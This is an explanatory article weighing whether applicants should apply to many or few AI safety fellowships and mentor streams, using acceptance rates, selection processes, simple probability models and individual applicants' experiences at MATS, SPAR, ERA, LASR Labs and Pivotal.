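# Applying to many AI safety fellowships and mentor streams, or to a few: the case for each and the evidence

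## How AI safety fellowships choose their fellows

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program in which a newcomer works under a mentor on research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some fellowships are full-time and paid, others part-time and unpaid. Most reject the large majority of applicants. Some people therefore advise applying to many programs, and to many mentors within a program, since selection is partly luck. Others advise writing a few strong applications, each tailored to a particular mentor. Which advice is better depends a good deal on who reads an application and at what stage, which varies by program.

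### Four programs

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) is a large fellowship. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and MATS pays them a $19,200 stipend and covers housing, food and travel. Mentors choose their own fellows, either alone or in small groups with a shared research agenda, and MATS calls each such mentor or group a stream. MATS tells applicants that its acceptance rate is about 4–7%.

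SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time, remote and unpaid. Participants join a mentor's project for three months, and SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* gives the commitment as 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in Spring 2026. The mentors decide whom to take, and they judge each project application separately. In SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the acceptance rates for Fall 2025 depend on how many projects a person applied to: 13% for one or two, 20% for three to five and 33% for six to ten. (People who apply to ten projects may of course differ from people who apply to one.)

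ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, with a £10,000 stipend. Its own staff select the fellows. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, they interview roughly the top 20% of applicants, then give a second interview to those who most excite them. ERA doesn't state a final acceptance rate there, but a blogger called yeedrag, who got an offer, recalled in December 2025 that it was something like 1%.

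LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) runs a full-time, 13-week programme in London and pays participants £15,000. They work in teams of three or four, and each team writes a research paper. LASR Labs also selects participants centrally, through a skills assessment and an interview. Its call for Winter 2027 applications doesn't give an acceptance rate.

At MATS and SPAR, applicants name the mentors or projects they want, and those mentors decide whom to accept. ERA finds mentors for its fellows after it has accepted them, and LASR Labs forms its project teams at the end of an introductory week. So applicants can tailor an application to one mentor's agenda and questions only at some programs. yeedrag disliked LASR Labs' approach because a person with a clear research topic can't know beforehand whether any project will suit them.

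### How competition grew at MATS

In Summer 2022, the first time MATS held open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. In Summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who finished every stage. The acceptance rate for prospective mentors also fell, from 100% in Summer 2022 to 27% for Winter 2026.

The most detailed counts are for Summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) for a cohort (intake of fellows) with about 120 places.

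It is unclear whether competition is still increasing. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for Summer 2024, 878 for the following winter, 1,454 for Summer 2025, 1,296 for Winter 2026 and 2,210 for Summer 2026. The last jump probably overstates the growth, because in Summer 2026 applicants no longer had to write to individual streams before MATS counted their application as complete. If 7% of the 1,454 people who finished in Summer 2025 got in, and those roughly 100 fellows were 4.3% of everyone who started, then about 2,400 people started. On this reading, the number of people trying for a place hardly changed in a year, and their chances improved slightly because MATS made more offers.

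The odds also vary by track, MATS's term for a broad research area containing many streams. In Summer 2026, 6.4% of applicants who selected the Empirical track got an offer, compared with 5.2% for Theory, 3.8% for Policy & Strategy and 2.2% for Compute Infrastructure. These figures overlap because applicants could select several tracks, and an offer from any stream counted as a success in every track the applicant had selected.

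### The MATS process, stage by stage

Applications for MATS's Winter 2027 cohort opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. In the general application, people described their background, gave contact details for two references, wrote two answers of about 200–600 words each, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They could choose any number of tracks, some of which had up to three more questions. MATS advises setting aside a few hours for the whole application. It encourages rejected applicants to reapply and says that an earlier attempt doesn't count against them.

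Central evaluations followed in September. Applicants to the Empirical track took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. Applicants who did well enough then chose and ranked streams. In the other six tracks, people who had passed the general application went straight to choosing streams. Each stream sets its own questions, which are usually short, though some mentors ask for a research proposal. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, people may apply to as many streams as they wish within the tracks where they have advanced.

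From October to early November, mentors read the applications to their own streams. They often invite applicants to an interview or a work test, such as drafting a research plan. Each stream then gives MATS a list of the applicants it wants, in order of preference, and anyone on at least one list counts as ranked. MATS matches these lists against the applicants' own preferences and sends each successful applicant a single offer. Someone wanted by four streams still gets one place, so applying to an extra stream mainly improves the chance of appearing on at least one list. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, runs a separate admissions process in parallel. MATS opens applications for the next cohort, Summer 2027, on December 17.

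This order is fairly new. Streams used to review their own applicants from the start, and people wrote their stream applications before anyone had narrowed the field. In one such round, yeedrag logged 4 hours on the general application, 13 on the stream applications, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The work test came from a mentor yeedrag had not applied to, and it did not lead to an offer. MATS tried a partly centralized review for Winter 2026. In its analysis of the change, MATS (2026) describes Summer 2026 as the first cohort with a centralized review.

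In that cohort a large language model screened the general applications and then graded the applicants who remained against written rubrics. For the Empirical track the grades fed into a central score:

central score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical part was based on machine-learning engineering, 30% on other software engineering and 20% on mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on whether the applicant's experience was directly relevant, adjacent or distant to the streams they chose. An applicant with a perfect record in a distant field would have lost a fifth of the maximum score before any mentor saw the application.

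More applicants were rejected on the central score than by mentors. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 got as far as applying to streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them.

The streams at MATS now share their first selection stages. For the 1,399 people who didn't reach the stream stage, 64% of the total, the number of streams they had hoped to try made no difference. Under the older system, one stream's reviewer could reject an applicant without affecting the other streams' decisions. Separate fellowships still work that way, so a low central score at MATS doesn't carry over to ERA or LASR Labs. Their decisions aren't fully independent, though, because applicants send all of them the same résumé and often the same references. Astra, a fellowship at the research center Constellation, let applicants reuse their MATS coding score and references, according to yeedrag.

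### What "noisy" can mean

MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", and much of the advice to apply widely rests on a similar belief. Noise here means variation in admissions decisions that doesn't reflect how well the applicant would do. But people who call admissions noisy can mean different things, and these don't all favor the same strategy.

They may mean that two reviewers would disagree about the same person. For example, two mentors with the same agenda and criteria might read the same application, and one might rank it third while the other leaves it off the list. If that happens often, each additional reader gives the applicant another chance.

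Or they may mean that the decision predicts later performance poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Application features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Only people who got in have ratings, so the relationship could well be stronger across the whole applicant pool. Reviewers can also agree perfectly and still predict poorly. If every program relied on the same uninformative test, they would all select fellows badly, but a rejected applicant would gain nothing by applying to more of them.

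A third possibility is that there are too few places for applicants of nearly equal strength. In Summer 2026, 63 people whom at least one MATS stream had ranked ended up on a waitlist. SPAR tells its applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than slots, so the difference between an accepted and a rejected person can be small. This shortage would exist even if reviewers were consistent and accurate. Applying to another program helps such a person if that program has more room or a weaker pool, but helps less if the same slightly stronger applicants have applied there too.

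Mistakes can also affect who gets in. SPAR first told yeedrag that no project had accepted them. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised by the result and got in touch. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got the place.

Mentors also want different things, and requirements vary widely among the streams in MATS's *Summer 2026*. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, wanted a strong mathematical background. A mentor in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, cared most about executing projects fast. In another stream, fit was roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. An applicant could rank near the top for one of these streams and miss the list for the other two without anybody having made a mistake. Requirements also differ between research areas. MATS found that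 interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI control, which deals with limiting the damage an untrustworthy system could do, favored software engineering and soft skills.

One way to distinguish a mentor's preferences from noise is to consider whether the mentor would make the same decision after reading the same application again a month later. A decision based on preferences would stay the same, but one affected by noise might change. Applicants can read about a mentor's preferences and choose streams accordingly, but they can respond to noise only by applying more times.

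MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 streams' ranked lists with the central score, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. The streams at the low end may have seen something that the score missed, or they may have ranked more or less at random, and many of the lists are too short to tell which. If two five-name lists agree perfectly, swapping the top and bottom names in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.60.

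## The case for applying to many programs and streams

In 2025 MATS told people that they "can and should apply" to every stream that interested them. Its FAQ set no limit on the number of mentors and compared the process to applying to PhD supervisors. At that time each mentor judged applicants mainly on their answers to that mentor's own questions, although every mentor could read the whole application. MATS now warns that applying to extra streams adds little, and a fellow who applied to nine for Autumn 2026 came to agree in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*.

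SPAR still tells people to "apply to lots of projects" and not to pin their hopes on one. Competition for its projects is very uneven. In Fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so someone who applies only to the best-known mentors faces the longest odds SPAR has to offer. (The project with five applicants may have needed a rare skill, of course, and SPAR also tells people to choose projects that match what they can already do.)

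In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael and Akash make a similar case for jobs, grants and degrees as well as internships. A first-round form often takes 30 to 120 minutes, and people can easily spend that long deciding whether to fill it in. Michael and Akash suggest about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and about five for someone who isn't. They admit that these numbers are more or less made up and think 50 would probably be too many.

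Their main reason is that people are bad at predicting which offers they'll get. Michael applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs that had looked like a poor fit. One of the organizations changed what it was looking for to suit him. An application can also help after a rejection. Someone who had run hiring rounds at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy replied that they often searched past applicants when another role came up, and had helped several people they rejected get jobs elsewhere.

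### Neel Nanda's selection process

Nanda calls his selection "super noisy", even though he asks for much more evidence than most mentors do. Applicants for the Winter 2026 cohort spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. The best 32 or so joined a paid online exploration phase, with three part-time weeks of preparation and then a two-week, full-time research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely determined which eight or so went on to the 12-week research phase. Nanda kept the five-week exploration phase for Summer 2026, again with about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

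About three-quarters of the people who do well enough on the first task therefore miss the research phase, though some join MATS anyway. Nanda reports that in cohort 8.0 (Summer 2025), five people he didn't select after the exploration phase found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part. If that round was about the same size, they were roughly a fifth of the people he turned down at that stage. So other mentors sometimes want people Nanda has turned down. But these five had also gained practice and contacts in the exploration phase, so their success doesn't show that sending the same application to a second mentor would have worked.

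Résumés don't seem to predict his choices very well either. Five of his eight fellows in cohort 8.0 had little earlier experience with interpretability, which is a reason for people with thin résumés not to rule themselves out.

Nanda thinks other programs are generally lower in quality than MATS but often still worth applying to, depending on the mentor. He doesn't suggest a number of applications or say that people in general should apply widely. Applying widely would take much longer if it included his own stream, because his application task takes 12 to 20 hours, enough time to complete the first round at several other programs. He has tried to make the task useful even to the people he rejects.

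### How the chances add up

Suppose that each application has the same chance p of leading to an offer, and that no decision affects or predicts any other. All n applications fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one offer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each application has a 5% chance of success, ten applications give a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95^10). The first application adds 5 percentage points to that chance, and the tenth still adds about 3. Most advice to apply widely relies on this calculation, which depends heavily on the decisions being independent.

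Stream outcomes at MATS aren't independent, because applicants must get through the central stages before any stream considers them. Suppose half of applicants get through, and each stream then has a 5% chance of making an offer. Someone who gets through has about a 40% chance of at least one offer from ten streams, so the overall chance is about 20%. Applying to more streams can't raise it above 50%.

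Half may be too high an estimate of the share of applicants who reach the stream stage. For Summer 2026, MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* counts 1,059 people at that stage, or 48% of applicants, but its outline of the process has only about the top 600 advancing, or 27%. With the lower figure, the result for ten streams is about 11%.

But MATS applicants choose their streams after they learn that they have passed the shared gate, so in this example their chance with ten streams is back at 40%. The gate is therefore mainly a reason to apply to other fellowships as well, and matters less to the choice of how many streams to try.

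Applicants also differ in ways that no one, including them, can see in advance. Suppose half of them have a 10% chance of an offer from each application and the other half have no chance at all. The average chance for a single application is still 5%. But only 33% of people who apply ten times now get an offer, because half of them are spending time on applications that can't succeed.

| Applications | Independent, 5% each | Same, behind a gate that half get through | Half have 10% each time, half have none |
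|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 32% | 44% |

In this last example, rejections also tell people something about which group they are in. Everyone in the hopeless group gets ten rejections out of ten. In the other group 0.9^10, or 35%, do. So a person with ten rejections belongs to the better group with probability

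0.35 / (0.35 + 1) = 26%

The applicant started with a 50% chance of being a good fit. One rejection would have lowered that to 47%, and five to 37%. After ten, their chance of success on the next application is 2.6%, about half what it was at the start. This matches Michael and Akash's view that one rejection is weak evidence about fit, because most applications are rejected, while many rejections for the same kind of role are decent evidence.

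Real applicants vary more than these two groups, and their chances change over time. Someone with almost no chance this year may have a fair chance after finishing a research project. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, and it recommends SPAR and similar programs as ways to get research experience. Someone who applies to both MATS and SPAR in the same season may be able to use the SPAR project in their next MATS application. The formula leaves out this benefit, which is one of the better reasons to apply to different kinds of programs.

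### Near misses

Applying broadly should help most when applicants are good enough but there aren't enough places for them. One mentor in MATS's Summer 2024 cohort (6.0) interviewed nine of 200 applicants and could accept only one, so the second-best applicant got the same result as the 200th. If the second-best applicant has a 30% chance with each of three similar mentors, applying to all three would give them a 66% chance of at least one offer. The 200th applicant would probably get three more rejections.

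It can be hard for applicants to tell which of the two they are, because many organizations send everyone they reject the same letter. SPAR, however, has a separate rejection letter for applicants in the top 10%, and Lateral Workshop, an introductory program, tells its top rejected applicants that they were close. An interview invitation is also informative. The eight people rejected after an interview with the mentor who had 200 applicants had already passed a cut that removed more than 95% of the pool, so they have good reason to keep applying for similar work. Someone rejected ten times without an interview has less reason to.

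MATS's matching data also give some support to applying beyond a few favorites. Of the 108 people who accepted an offer in Summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The other 18 joined streams that weren't on their preference lists, often because they hadn't submitted one. If the 24 had applied only to their top three streams, they would have missed the places they took. Some of them might have won a place at one of those three by spending the extra time there, so 24 is an upper limit on the number of places the group would have lost.

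### What one more application is worth

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* sets an applicant's chance against the hours. Pivotal runs a research fellowship that grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and it built a calculator for people who found its acceptance rate discouraging. The examples fit this formula:

expected value = P × (financial value + intangible value − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

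P is the chance of getting in. The financial value covers the stipend, travel, accommodation and meals. The intangible value is what the applicant would pay for the mentorship, the contacts and the chance to do good.

One of Pivotal's two fictional applicants is an undergraduate who considers the fellowship a stretch and puts P at 2%. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other ways, and the student would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. Getting in would therefore leave the student £12,500 better off. Applying takes four hours at £20 an hour, and Pivotal adds a flat £10 for what a person learns by applying:

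0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180

Applying is worthwhile unless P is below about 0.6%. Adding another mentor within the same application takes 15 to 90 minutes, which costs this student £5 to £30, so it needs to raise the chance of a place by only 0.04 to 0.24 percentage points to be worthwhile.

One more mentor has to improve the odds by much more in Pivotal's other example, a professional with a 10% chance who values an hour at £60 and would give up £16,000 in salary. Counting £10,000 of intangible value, this person gains only £1,500 by getting in as a normal fellow, so three hours of work gives an expected loss of £20. Another mentor has to add between 1 and 6 percentage points to be worth the time. Pivotal suggests that people in this position write a short, targeted application, and cutting the work to two hours raises the expected value to £40.

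These results depend on inputs that are mostly guesses. The student's £8,000 of intangible value is more than half of what the fellowship is worth to them, and without it the expected value drops from £180 to £20. The probability of acceptance is even less certain. Pivotal says it can't tell people their chances, and few applicants could tell from their own résumés whether their chance is 2% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, the student loses about £8 on average. A reader who replied to Pivotal expected a small group of strong applicants and a majority with almost no chance, in which case the acceptance rate would be a poor estimate of almost any applicant's chances.

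The same reader, who was already sending as many applications as they had energy for, objected that time spent on one application often comes at the expense of another. Suppose the student could spend the same four hours applying to an equally valuable program with a 4% chance of getting in. That application would be worth £430, so choosing Pivotal instead would be a mistake even though the calculator shows a profit. People who are short of time need to compare programs by value per hour. Pivotal answered that these applicants can put a higher price on their time, and that the months spent on the fellowship matter far more than the few hours spent applying.

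One also can't simply add up the results for several fellowships, because a person can take only one place at a time. If the student applied to ten programs just like Pivotal, with independent decisions, the chance of at least one offer would be 18%. The ten applications together would be worth about £1,590, slightly less than the £1,800 that adding them up would give. The difference is small because the student is unlikely to get two offers. It would be much larger for a strong applicant, who has less reason to keep applying after the first few.

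In its 2026 call, Pivotal put its acceptance rate at around 3% and said that applying was "usually worth it" for people with a plausible fit. Pivotal has a reason to encourage applications, since a program gains from a larger pool while applicants put in most of the time. But it has also tried to reduce that time by shortening its forms. The main one should now take most people less than an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes.

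### Applicants who tried widely

Several people have described getting a place after a run of rejections. One, in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, applied to every open fellowship, was rejected by several and then got into MATS. People who apply everywhere and get nothing are probably less likely to write about it, so these accounts aren't good evidence of how often the approach works. The more detailed ones do show how much work the extra applications took and where the offers came from.

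yeedrag applied to seven programs and logged about 61 hours, counting only once a coding test that two of them shared. MATS and MARS, a part-time research program that starts with two weeks in Cambridge, said no. SPAR, ERA and Astra made offers. LASR Labs invited yeedrag to a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's offer, and one internship was still undecided. yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted about 8% of applicants that round, far more than ERA's 1% or so, yet ERA was the one that made an offer. A person who had applied only to MATS, on the grounds that its odds were better, would have had nothing.

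yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS and 3.5 applying to ERA. Most fellowships ask similar questions, so yeedrag could largely copy the polished answers from the MATS form into the others. An applicant who has written one good general application can therefore add a second program in much less time than the first one took.

yeedrag received the SPAR offer only after SPAR corrected a mistaken rejection. yeedrag had applied to five projects, two of which asked no questions of their own, and the whole application took eight hours plus one hour of interviews. The five applications drew interest from two mentors, and both noticed that something had gone wrong. The case shows that a rejection isn't always a judgment on the applicant, though it would be a stretch to recommend applying widely as insurance against clerical mistakes. yeedrag advises applying to about five SPAR projects, and not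 only to those with famous mentors.

Another applicant applied to MATS's cohort 6.0, which had 40 mentors to choose from. Twelve mentors invited this person to interview and five wanted to accept them, which the applicant later learned was unusual. The applicant tracked 31 hours of work in total, of which only six or seven went on written answers to mentors' first questions. Most of the rest went on follow-up questions, interviews and preparation, so the applicant spent most of the time on mentors who were already interested.

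The written answers also seem to have mattered less than the applicant expected. The applicant answered questions for 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them. One of the offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had skipped for lack of time.

This applicant probably had something many mentors wanted, since hardly anyone would get five offers if mentors' decisions were nearly independent, each with a 5% chance of an offer. In interviews, mentors asked most about the applicant's work on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and their work at the evaluation organization METR on testing how well AI systems act autonomously. MATS had rejected the applicant in earlier rounds. At the time, the applicant wondered whether they should have applied to more mentors, but later thought that a lack of exciting AI safety research had probably held them back more.

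## The case for a few applications tailored to a mentor

### MATS's advice since 2022

In its call for the Winter 2022 cohort, MATS said that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams, though it would judge each application independently and people should feel free to send several. The program had 17 mentors, and each stream had its own selection questions, some of them very hard. Applicants to the stream run by Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar had to attempt either a set of three problems or a single problem that began with solving alignment under some simplifying assumptions.

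MATS repeated the warning almost word for word for Winter 2024–25 (cohort 7.0). At the time, mentors relied heavily on applicants' answers to the mentors' own questions, so a hurried answer undermined much of the evidence they had about an applicant.

In 2025 MATS encouraged people to apply to every stream that interested them, but it later seems to have moved away from that advice. A fellow who joined in Autumn 2026 recalls being told officially that applying to more streams doesn't give much better results. That would fit with MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, which concludes that extra streams help little after accounting for an applicant's central score. For Winter 2027, though, MATS tells applicants in its FAQ only that there is no cap on the number of streams. Its advice page covers research record, skills relevant to the chosen stream and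 references, and leaves the number of streams to the applicant.

### A fellow who applied to nine streams

The Autumn 2026 fellow at first thought the official advice was silly. They applied to nine streams and, in roughly a week, answered 14 questions and took two tests of about 90 minutes each. The answers came to about 4,500 words and took 20 to 25 hours. Eight streams rejected them, and they received an offer from the other, which was run by OpenAI's safety team and was one of their top choices.

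The fellow estimated that a strong answer took about two hours, so 14 of them would have taken 28 hours. The average answer therefore got less time than the fellow thought it needed. They most regret applying to Meta's superintelligence stream, because its work didn't excite them much and the application took around 1,000 words, more than a fifth of the total. They now recommend choosing three to five streams and preferring those with several mentors, since one set of answers can then reach several people.

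The fellow had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores people were posting online. In the interview they got the impression that their essay was the main reason OpenAI had invited them. The essay described which models they would run, how intermediate results would change their thinking and what evaluations they would use. But the application had other strengths, since they had co-written two mathematics papers and one on automated planning, and were doing a software internship at a well-known company.

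The fellow also credits luck. Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had both rejected them before MATS, so it was their second attempt to work with OpenAI that succeeded, which supports applying widely. They also could not have known which of the nine streams would accept them. Four streams picked at random from the nine would have included OpenAI's only 44% of the time, but it was one of the fellow's favorites, so it would probably have made a shorter list anyway.

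The fellow's recommended plan doesn't involve much more work on each stream. They suggest 12 hours for three to five streams, or 2.4 to 4 hours each, compared with the 2.2 to 2.8 hours they spent. Most of the benefit would come from saving around ten hours. They put their total time on MATS at 35 to 40 hours and think 24 would have been enough.

### Useful and wasted tailoring

Before the interview, the fellow spent a lot of time reading the interviewer's past papers, and none of them came up. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, the 2024 applicant with five offers similarly describes studying mentors' papers as if for a quiz, then finding that some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their earlier work. Some general reading did help, for example on adversarial robustness. The interviews were mostly about research ideas for a question the mentor planned to study, with follow-up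 questions asking the applicant to be more concrete.

It seems better to prepare one's own ideas than to memorize the mentor's. The Autumn 2026 fellow was caught slightly off guard when asked about their own essay in the interview, and wishes they had reread it. They also suggest writing about a topic that few others will choose, and not proposing a follow-up that a paper already suggests. They think it was a mistake to write one of their essays for Anthropic about natural language autoencoders, a very popular topic at the time. The fellow admits that these are guesses from one successful applicant.

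Choosing the right streams takes less time than writing proposals and may matter more. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares what different families of streams wanted in Summer 2026. Among applicants to interpretability streams, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.2 times the odds of appearing on a stream's list, with the other scores held equal. The figure was about 1.2 for AI control and oversight streams and about 0.9 for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. A strong mathematician can therefore do some useful tailoring just by choosing interpretability streams.

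Relevant research experience seems to matter too. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tested which parts of the central score best predicted whether a stream would want an applicant. It gave research skill 57% of the weight, up from the 50% MATS had used, and machine-learning engineering none. The research skill score was discounted when an applicant's experience was less relevant to the chosen streams. MATS found these discounts close to optimal, but it only tried counting distant experience at 40% to 70% of its value, never in full, so the test can't show how much relevance matters apart from research skill.

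One person who has reviewed applications for MATS advises applicants to link to their unpublished code or papers, because reviewers rarely ask for work listed as "available on request" unless they are already seriously considering an offer.

MATS bars applicants from using a language model to write any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify people who do. Without such a rule, applicants could use a model to tailor applications with almost no effort, and would have little reason to limit how many they submit. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also reports that text flagged as AI-written was associated with slightly worse results in Summer 2026.

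### How to divide 20 hours

Suppose an applicant has 20 hours to divide among ten, five or two applications. The chances of success below are assumptions, and the last column is calculated as if the decisions were independent.

| Applications | Hours each | Assumed chance each | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 10 | 12% | 23% |

Five applications do best here because doubling the time spent on each from two hours to four more than doubles its chance of success. If four hours gave only a 5% chance, five applications would give a 23% chance of at least one success, and ten two-hour applications would be better. The two options are equal when the four-hour chance is just under 6%. Two ten-hour applications would each need about a 17% chance to match the original five.

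When the chances are small, the best plan is roughly the one with the highest chance per hour. The two-hour applications give 1.5 percentage points per hour, the four-hour ones 1.75 and the ten-hour ones 1.2. Another hour on an application is worthwhile as long as it adds more than the average hour spent on it so far. If each hour helped less than the one before, the best plan would be to send as many quick applications as possible. Tailoring is better only when the first few hours achieve little, for instance because a mentor can't use a research proposal until it is specific. This is more likely for a stream that requires a full proposal, or for Nanda's research task, than for one that requires only a few sentences.

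Applicants also need time to read about each mentor before they start writing. At 20 minutes each, ten mentors take more than three hours, which favors sending fewer applications. Reusing answers makes it easier to send more. Suppose the first application takes four hours and each later one takes two, because half the material carries over, and each still has a 7% chance of an offer. The applicant can then send nine in 20 hours, with a 48% chance of at least one offer. A résumé, an account of past projects and a general statement of interest are easy to reuse. A proposal written around one mentor's agenda may not be, so the time saved depends heavily on what the forms ask for.

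The order in the table doesn't depend on everyone having the same chance. If half of applicants had no chance anywhere and the other half had double the assumed chances, the results would be 23%, 26% and 21%. But the differences are small, so modest errors in the assumed chances could easily reverse the order.

### SPAR's advice

SPAR advises people both to tailor their applications and to apply widely. Its mentors often want something very specific, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning models, so it suggests searching the project list for keywords like "PyTorch" or "law" and applying to projects that match the skills one already has. It also marks projects that have received few applications. In Fall 2025, one project received 249 applications and another received five. If each had taken two people, the average applicant's chance would have been 0.8% at the first and 40% at the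 second. Polishing an application is unlikely to make up for that difference. SPAR warns that places on marked projects can fill up fast once people notice the badge.

People who applied to more SPAR projects were more likely to get a place, but they seem to have had less success per application. If we take the middle of each range and treat decisions as independent, people who sent one or two applications had about a 9% chance with each, compared with about 5% for those who sent three to five or six to ten. People who sent only one or two may have put more work into each, or applicants may just have started with the projects that suited them best.

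### Time that could go into research

A more radical view is that most newcomers should spend much less time applying. One person who began a full-time move into AI safety in March 2025 spent about seven months mainly on applications before giving up on that approach. They came to think that repeated applications train people to look competent rather than become competent. They now recommend picking a risk to work on, finding the people already working on it and offering them specific help for free. That help is tailored to the recipient, as a good application would be, and offering it sometimes works very well. One organizer handed over Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs the aisafety.com resources, to a volunteer who had been helping out competently for a while.

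Many readers agreed but pointed out that few people can afford to work unpaid. Some suggested doing a project for a few hours a week alongside a job, and one proposed spending 80% of the time on projects and 20% on applications, but admitted the numbers were random. Policy work is also hard to start without contacts and credentials. Another reader became a better writer by doing work tests for training programs, and got useful feedback from some of them. The original author doesn't discourage people from applying if they have good reason to expect an offer.

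The objection is strongest for people who spend months applying. The Autumn 2026 fellow spent about a working week on MATS, and yeedrag's applications to seven programs took about a week and a half. Skipping those applications wouldn't free enough time for much research. But someone who has already sent several good applications might well gain more from starting a project than from sending the next few. The 2024 applicant's main advice to their past self was to build strong machine-learning research experience, and research done for one application can help with all the later ones.

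It is also unclear how much a fellowship helps. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS, SPAR, ERA and LASR Labs, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. In a MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might have entered the field anyway. One of MATS's directors replied that the program mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and cited alumni survey results in which 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. These answers are participants' guesses, so they can't establish how much the program helped.

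This uncertainty makes each place worth less to applicants, however many they apply for. It affects the intangible value of the fellowship, but not the stipend and housing. In Pivotal's example of an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting in, halving the intangible value would cut the expected value of applying from £180 to £100.

### The cost to reviewers

An extra application can help one person without helping applicants as a group, because the number of places stays the same. If everyone applied to twice as many streams, mentors would have twice as much to read. In Summer 2026, the 160 people who applied to 16 or more MATS streams made up 15% of those at the stream stage but sent about 40% of the roughly 8,900 stream applications. MATS suggested that a soft cap of ten might help if reviewers' time was the main constraint, but saw no strong case for it because weak candidates rarely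 applied to many streams.

Fellowships also repeat each other's work when they assess the same applicants. The person who applied to every open fellowship before getting into MATS suggests that programs write detailed references for promising people they reject, so that the next program can spend less time assessing them. Writing these references would take time, and the practice probably wouldn't spread unless large programs such as MATS adopted it first.

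In some specialties, applicants to US medical residencies, the hospital posts where new doctors train, can send a limited number of "signals" to the programs they most want. According to *The Society of Academic Urology*, urology adopted signals because people were sending more applications each year and programs struggled to tell who was really interested. *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties* reports that in an early trial in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery), applicants got interview offers from 58% of the programs they signaled and 14% of the others. Applicants presumably signaled programs that suited them, so the signals may not have caused the whole difference.

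The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) found that signals contributed to a fall in the average number of applications per person. Where a specialty had only one type of signal, programs interviewed almost nobody who hadn't sent them one. Some specialties have both silver signals and scarcer gold ones. In anesthesiology, AAMC data for the 2026 season show that gold signals had a 59% interview rate when the applicant preferred the program's region, but 25% when the applicant stated no regional preference.

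These results support the idea that evidence of real interest helps, but a signal is different from a tailored essay. Programs take a signal seriously, though it takes no time to send, because each applicant has only a few, whereas someone with enough free time can write 20 tailored essays. Signals also mean less when applicants have more of them. After otolaryngology raised the number per applicant from five to 25, signaling a program became close to a requirement for joining it. *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties* found that 95.5% of successful applicants in 2024 had signaled the program they joined, up from less than 40% in the first year.

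Signals don't necessarily save reviewers much work, either. In *Inaugural year of preference signaling in IM subspecialty fellowships*, program directors in internal medicine found them useful for choosing whom to interview but didn't think they reduced the burden of review. Programs with very large applicant pools may use signals to screen out applications. In hematology-oncology, where most programs received more than 400 applications, a quarter reported reading only those with a signal.

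## How random selection is and whether extra applications help

### The source of the MATS figures

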